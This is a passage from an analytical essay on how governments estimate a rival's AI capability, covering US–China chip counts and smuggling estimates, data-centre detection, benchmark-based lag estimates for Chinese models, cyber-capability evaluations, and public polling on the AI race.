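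He may be slightly too generous. He notes that the agencies also overestimated the Soviet nuclear stockpile in the early 1950s, and one of those overestimates went into NSC 68. The Korean War, which began two months after NSC 68 was completed, probably did more than that figure to raise American defence spending.

Garthoff also observes that the harmless errors caused no dispute among the agencies and never became public issues. The estimate of medium bombers, which was too low by half, was off by more aircraft than the overestimate of heavy bombers, but no service or senator campaigned on it. The bomber and missile gaps gave the Air Force an argument for weapons it already wanted and the Democrats an argument against Eisenhower.

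Mistaken estimates contributed most directly to war in Russia's case in 1904 and Germany's in 1941. Both governments misjudged the enemy's present strength, and public controversy played little part in either decision. They expected to win easily, so their leaders had less reason to check their estimates. These cases may not be typical, though, because historians study errors that preceded disasters far more closely than errors that did not.

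## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI programme

Governments that once counted a rival's missiles now also try to judge its progress in artificial intelligence (AI). An AI programme builds models, which are programs that can answer questions, write software and do other tasks. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Training and running models takes computing power, or compute, which analysts usually count in chips or operations. The chips sit in data centres and use a great deal of electricity. The methods researchers devise determine how much a developer gets out of its chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run and test it.

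### What each part reveals

Satellite photographs could show how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites, but their roofs conceal how many chips are inside. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines satellite images with building permits and company documents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in particular data centres and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

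Electricity needs can show whether a buyer's story is plausible. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. According to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts. Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts of total capacity, so many of the servers probably went elsewhere.

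Trade statistics can also reveal signs of diverted chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures rarely match.

Company accounts are harder to interpret. Epoch AI used the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors to estimate how much memory smugglers had sent to China. It treated revenue above the usual level as coming from smuggling and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative. A rise in memory prices, for example, would also raise revenue.

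Researchers and insiders can reveal things that photographs can't. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, concluded that Huawei's 910C chip performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it takes about four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Calculations in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* put the number between three and five, depending on the Huawei model.

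### How many chips Huawei makes

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers rely partly on Huawei, the country's leading designer of such chips. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ at least fourfold. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000.

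Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chinese firms also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that leading AI chips need) before American controls on it took effect. An estimate based only on Chinese factories would miss these parts.

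Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, the same number the company reportedly expects to ship. Epoch estimates that about 750,000 of them will use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply. Another 430,000 will use foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 will use memory smuggled in during 2026.

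SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, started from factory capacity instead. It calculated that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production to Huawei. That is an upper limit, and it shows how misleading factory capacity can be when something else is scarce. American analysts had a similar problem in the 1950s when they estimated Soviet bomber production from a factory's floor space.

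A Huawei chip does less work than an Nvidia one, so analysts convert both into H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, puts Huawei's total at 1 to 2 percent of American output. The two estimates are closer than they look, because American output also includes AI chips designed by other companies.

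Converting different chips to a common unit raises a version of the index-number problem, because the result depends on what is measured. Epoch's H100-equivalents compare how fast chips do arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's best 2026 chip is worth half an H100, but its memory is about as fast as an H100's. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 measured by arithmetic, and 3.2 percent measured by memory speed. Arithmetic usually matters more for training models and memory speed for answering users, so Huawei is closer to Nvidia in answering users than in training models.

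### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). But senators did not learn how many chips had reached China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes his answers as evasive and calls that number the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish.

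Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, about 280,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. If half of those chips really reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a true total of about 175,000, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 1.4 million. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is 25 percent, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion, though smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

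The second method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but a seller might sell anywhere from 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The two methods give central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch combines into a single estimate of 660,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, used the grey-market method for 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* drew on CNAS's figures. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026) gives a total in electrical power, using data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers.

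| Source | Period | Chips smuggled into China | Range (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | to November 2026 | over 1.5 gigawatts | none given |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.5 million of them. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the 1.5 gigawatts into "up to 1.5 million" chips. Many of the smuggled chips are newer and use more power each, so the true number is probably lower, although each one does more work. The SemiAnalysis figure covers almost a year more than Epoch's, so the two may be compatible.

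Counts of documented cases are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments in trade records, worth $13.4 million in total, and wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade. In May 2025 RAND put the highest estimates of smuggling at tens of thousands of chips.

A single case can change the estimates greatly. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, accounts for about two-fifths of the alleged total in Epoch's first method because an Nvidia audit in late 2025 failed to find 50,000 of them. Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of the missing chips at other warehouses, but it has not said how many it counted. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

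Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which was generally legal until new American rules in November 2026. A count of chips inside China leaves out these rented chips. Legal purchases are now small by comparison. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington approved sales in December 2025. He concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

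ChinaTalk estimates China's total AI compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting bought, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated that China's AI companies would need about 2.8 million for their work. The second estimate only weakly confirms the first, because the analyst already knew the first result and describes the method as less precise.

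Uncertainty about the present makes projections even less certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States will have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. Strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals, and an end to H200 sales, would raise that to twelve times. By 2030 the lead could then be five to seventeen times, depending on how many chips China makes.

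### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Even an exact count of China's chips would not show how good its models are. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the best American models, on several mathematics and programming tests. A month earlier DeepSeek had estimated in a technical report that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost $5.6 million.

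DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run. That run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, or 2.8 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Its report noted that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would have been about $60 million for that run at around $30,000 each.

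Many investors took $5.6 million to be roughly the cost of a frontier model and concluded that developers would need far fewer chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Some observers decided that American export controls had failed, and others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding a large stock of banned chips.

Later evidence showed that DeepSeek was well funded and had good methods. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, had spent about $180 million on two data centres, more than 30 times the reported cost of the training run. Only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, all of them large technology firms. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion.

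The episode also did not show that DeepSeek could do without Nvidia. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the American limits of 2022, and the United States did not ban it until October 2023. When DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

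### Why chips do not reveal capability

DeepSeek saved compute through better methods, such as using only a small part of the model for each word, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. An outsider who knew how many chips DeepSeek had, but not its methods, would have underestimated the model. The CIA had a similar difficulty with Soviet industry, because it could count workers and machines but had to estimate how efficiently factories used them.

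A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models this way. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages they trained on could contain text written by AI. A developer that distils gets some of the benefit of another developer's compute, so its methods look better than they are. The developer also depends on access to the stronger model. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027.

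Outsiders rarely know how a country divides its chips between training models and serving customers. Half of Huawei's expected output in 2026 is a chip designed mainly for one stage of answering users, so total output can overstate training capacity. But RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far less can still produce a strong one. Suppose one country has 2 million H100-equivalents and uses 5 percent of them for a single training run, while a rival has 20 million and uses half a percent. Both runs use 100,000, and the two models may be equally good, although the rival can run many more experiments and serve many more customers.

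Total compute is therefore a better guide to how widely a country can use AI than to the quality of its best model.

### Finding hidden data centres

Researchers have studied what governments could detect if they agreed to limit AI development. Most proposals for such agreements set a compute threshold and require monitoring of any group of chips above it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is most likely to fail, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

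| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also make large sites easier to detect than small ones. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out to a power company, though it could also be a Bitcoin mine or a paper mill. A 100-chip site is harder to pick out because millions of businesses use as much power.

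These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could disguise the cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders could rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

More efficient training methods make a rival's AI programme harder to see. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s for 100 days, and researchers cut the compute needed to a third each year, then after about two years 1,000 chips could do it in the same time, and the site would look like a hotel from above. After about four years, 100 chips would be enough, and they would fit in a shipping container. A developer willing to wait could shrink the site sooner by running fewer chips for longer.

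Developers can also spread one training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. This is one reason they would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Chips are easier to follow from the factory because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones and three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before it began.

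Epoch's central estimate of the compute already smuggled would fill 66 data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Inspectors could count declared chips and rerun some of the work a data centre claimed to have done. Timing how quickly future chips respond to servers around the world could also verify their location. Scher and Thiergart expected most of these technical methods to need years of development, but thought that interviews and protection for whistleblowers would probably work. Whistleblowers can report a site that satellites would miss, but small sites employ fewer people who might talk.

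## Testing a rival's AI models from outside

Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their best models, so a foreign government can download and test them, whereas the CIA could rarely test a new Soviet weapon. Outsiders tested several Chinese models in 2026, soon after their release. The testers' estimates of how far these models trailed American ones ranged from a few weeks to about eight months, largely because they measured different skills in different units.

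### How CAISI turns scores into months

The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. The table shows results on six of them for DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate based on a subset of the tasks.

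| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
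| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | All nine benchmarks | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. It gives each AI model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is

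p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

The same lead looks large or small depending on how hard the tasks are. If DeepSeek's model solves 10 percent of a set of equally hard tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 61 percent. If DeepSeek's model solves 97 percent of an easier set, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.8 percent. Mathematics benchmarks on which every leading model scores near 100 percent are therefore of little use for judging who is ahead.

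To convert points into months, CAISI plots the scores of each country's record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to each set. The lag is how long ago American models were as capable as the Chinese model is now. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If American models gained 460 points in those eight months, or about 58 a month, the margin of error in DeepSeek's score (28 points either way) equals only about half a month either way.

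The choice of tasks matters much more. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek's model was nearly level in mathematics but far behind in hacking and abstract puzzles, so a tester who left out those two fields would have found a shorter lag.

### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

*Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of an annual report by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded that the American lead over China had "effectively closed". As of March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent.

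That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The Next Web (2026) gives ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower rating.

The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same votes would give a gap of 1.6 percent. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

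The two results are compatible. People who compare answers to everyday questions may see little difference between a new model and one from eight months earlier, since both answer well. The difference shows on CAISI's harder tasks. Stanford HAI also warns that a high ranking on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the website rather than general ability.

### Can outsiders trust the eight months?

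DeepSeek's own report placed V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, so there is no sign that DeepSeek made up its results. The disagreement came from tasks that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

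Private tests keep developers from training their models on the questions, whether deliberately or because the questions appear on web pages in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag CAISI found is about what one would expect from a suite that includes private tests.

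Only the evaluator can check whether private tasks are fair. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It could still have chosen tasks that happened to suit American models.

CAISI also has a stake in how its evaluations turn out. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". It also describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. A government that wants credit for its AI policy benefits from a weak rival, so CAISI's incentive is the opposite of the Air Force's in the 1950s.

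The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised this objection, writing that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It noted that CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also read CAISI's result as a lag that grows over time.

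However, CAISI has published results that do not suit that agenda. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI (2025) reported in December that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, by 93.1 to 91.8 percent. Epoch AI, which has no such stake, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

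Eight months is therefore a plausible lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The widening trend is much less certain, and CAISI's next result did not continue it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of about six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

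### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish them by 27 July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claimed frontier performance in coding, office work and reasoning. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). All three American models were less than two months old.

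The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone" and suggested that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. Its main evidence was that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

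One private test supported the enthusiasm. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported results from a benchmark of realistic office tasks, such as producing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of input files. The questions are secret, so Moonshot could not have trained on them. Moonshot's model came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Fable 5 at 1,574. Axios had reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8, but on this benchmark it cost more to run and took nearly an hour per task.

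scaling01 was more sceptical. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included none on hacking and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, early results put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The blogger then measured the lag on two indexes that combine many benchmarks. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind. On Epoch AI's, which uses item response theory and so allows for the difficulty of each benchmark, it was four to five months behind.

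| Source of estimate | Model compared | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.5 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| CAISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI index | Best Chinese model, average since 2023 | 7 months |

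All these figures measure how long ago American models were at the Chinese model's level. Estimating how long a Chinese developer will need to match today's best American model requires a projection. scaling01 extended past trends and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, by about March 2027, or 11 months later.

### The British and American hacking tests

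One week after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks "significantly below" that of the newest American models.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

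In the other test, the model must break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines by completing 32 steps in order. A human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
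| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The results cover only hacking, so they do not refute the claim that Kimi K3 was near the frontier at office work or web design. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. The two institutes had to limit their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They also turned off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what the public can make them do.

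"Significantly below" also depends on which American models are compared. In its report on GLM-5.2 earlier that month, CAISI gave ExploitBench scores of 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 41 percent for GPT-5.5, which was on the market by the end of April. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, not far below either model. It therefore probably lagged in hacking by closer to three or four months than to a year, but the newest American models had improved very quickly in those months.

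The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling American models. If the accusation is true, Moonshot's models would learn little about hacking from models that refuse to help with it. But the security company Irregular later tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it ran itself, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did well on self-contained hacking tasks and was good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that UK AISI had already found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models was shrinking during 2026.

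### After Kimi K3

In July scaling01 predicted that nobody would talk of China catching up once Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models, including GPT-6. That was wrong on at least one index. On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot promised to publish the model's parameters on 4 November.

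Press estimates continued to differ. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Stanford had given 2.7 percent in March, so either the newspaper used another measure or the gap was not a record low. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

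### Models that no outsider can test

Most of these comparisons cover only released models, but developers use and test new models internally first. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic then withheld it from the general public.

If American developers hold back models for longer than Chinese ones do, public tests understate the American lead. Suppose a new Chinese model matches an American one released five months ago. If the American developer held its model for six weeks before release and the Chinese developer held its own for two, the models were finished about six months apart. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online post from spring 2026, estimated the gap at under two months for released models but about six months once it counted Mythos. The post assumed that Chinese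 developers release models within a couple of weeks of finishing them, which outsiders cannot confirm.

An unreleased model may also be further ahead in some skills than in others. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5, but the two scored 80 and 78 percent at rewriting programs. Leaving Mythos out of a comparison would greatly understate the American lead in hacking but hardly change the estimated lead in rewriting programs.

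On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The news site The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

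Outsiders could not see this ability directly in the benchmark scores of released models. The best public clue came three days earlier, when the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Chinese analysts now know that the ability exists, but not how far it extends or which systems it threatens. American analysts face the same problem with Chinese developers, because they cannot download models that those developers keep to themselves. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that other developers could too, and they might not announce it.

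### When a score overstates a model

A published score can also make a model look more useful than it is. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, whose tasks Z.ai could not have seen, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro had two months earlier, although it led on most of the public benchmarks.

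Some public benchmarks also contain invalid questions. A review cited by Stanford HAI found that the share of invalid questions in widely used tests ranged from 2 percent in one mathematics benchmark to 42 percent in another.

Even an accurate score does not show whether people use the model for anything that matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although its release in January 2025 alarmed investors. That is surely an exaggeration, since NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent that year. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because many people download a famous model only to try it once. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

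Analysts who rely on public scores may therefore overestimate a rival's released models while underestimating what it has not released. The two errors could cancel out, but they may differ in size.

### Who the public thinks is ahead

Even before Kimi K3 appeared, more Americans thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Every estimate of model capability from the first half of 2026 put American models ahead, if only slightly, so the public seems to have overestimated China, as it did Japan in 1989.

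Some respondents may have judged AI development by something other than the best model. The Next Web notes that China files about 70 percent of the world's AI patents and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Anyone who uses such measures has reason to put China first.

A poll published the same month found very different opinions among Americans. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to GZERO Media (2026). Futurism reports that 51 percent of the Americans surveyed thought the United States was leading, 24 percent thought China was, and 25 percent did not know.

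| Answer from US adults, June 2026 | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | not reported |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

Pew's option of "about equally advanced" explains only part of the difference. An extra answer should lower the share choosing each country, so it may help explain why fewer people chose the United States, but not why more chose China. The rest must come from the wording or the samples. Public First asked about "capability and innovation", while Pew asked who was more advanced in developing AI.

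Public First found that respondents in 11 countries outside the United States thought China led in AI. The exceptions were Japan, India and Vietnam. At least 40 percent in Canada, Britain and France thought China was ahead, and only 23 percent in Germany thought the United States was, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Public First did not poll in China. People did not necessarily trust the models they thought most capable. The Next Web reports that they trusted models from their own country most.

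In the Pew survey, 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so (54 versus 34 percent) and to think the United States was already ahead (17 versus 9 percent).

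## When AI capability grows faster than estimates can be updated

An estimate describes a rival as it was when analysts gathered their evidence. If the rival's economy grows by 6 percent a year, a year-old figure is about 6 percent too low. By comparison, Rhodium thinks China's official GDP is 11 percent too high. If some ability of the rival's AI doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, and a year-old figure is too low by a factor of eight.

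### How quickly a figure goes out of date

If a quantity doubles every D months and an estimate of it is L months old, the true figure is 2^(L ÷ D) times the estimate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has estimated D for a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, and later that they doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025.

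The table shows how many times larger the true figure is than an estimate of a given age.

| What is growing | Estimate 1 month old | 6 months old | 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| An economy, by 6% a year | 1.005 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers in 1965–70, by 46% a year | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| An ability that doubles every 7 months | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| An ability that doubles every 4 months | 1.2 | 2.8 | 8 |
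| An ability that doubles every 3.5 months | 1.2 | 3.3 | 11 |

A model that can complete software tasks eight times as long does not make a country's economy or army eight times as strong.

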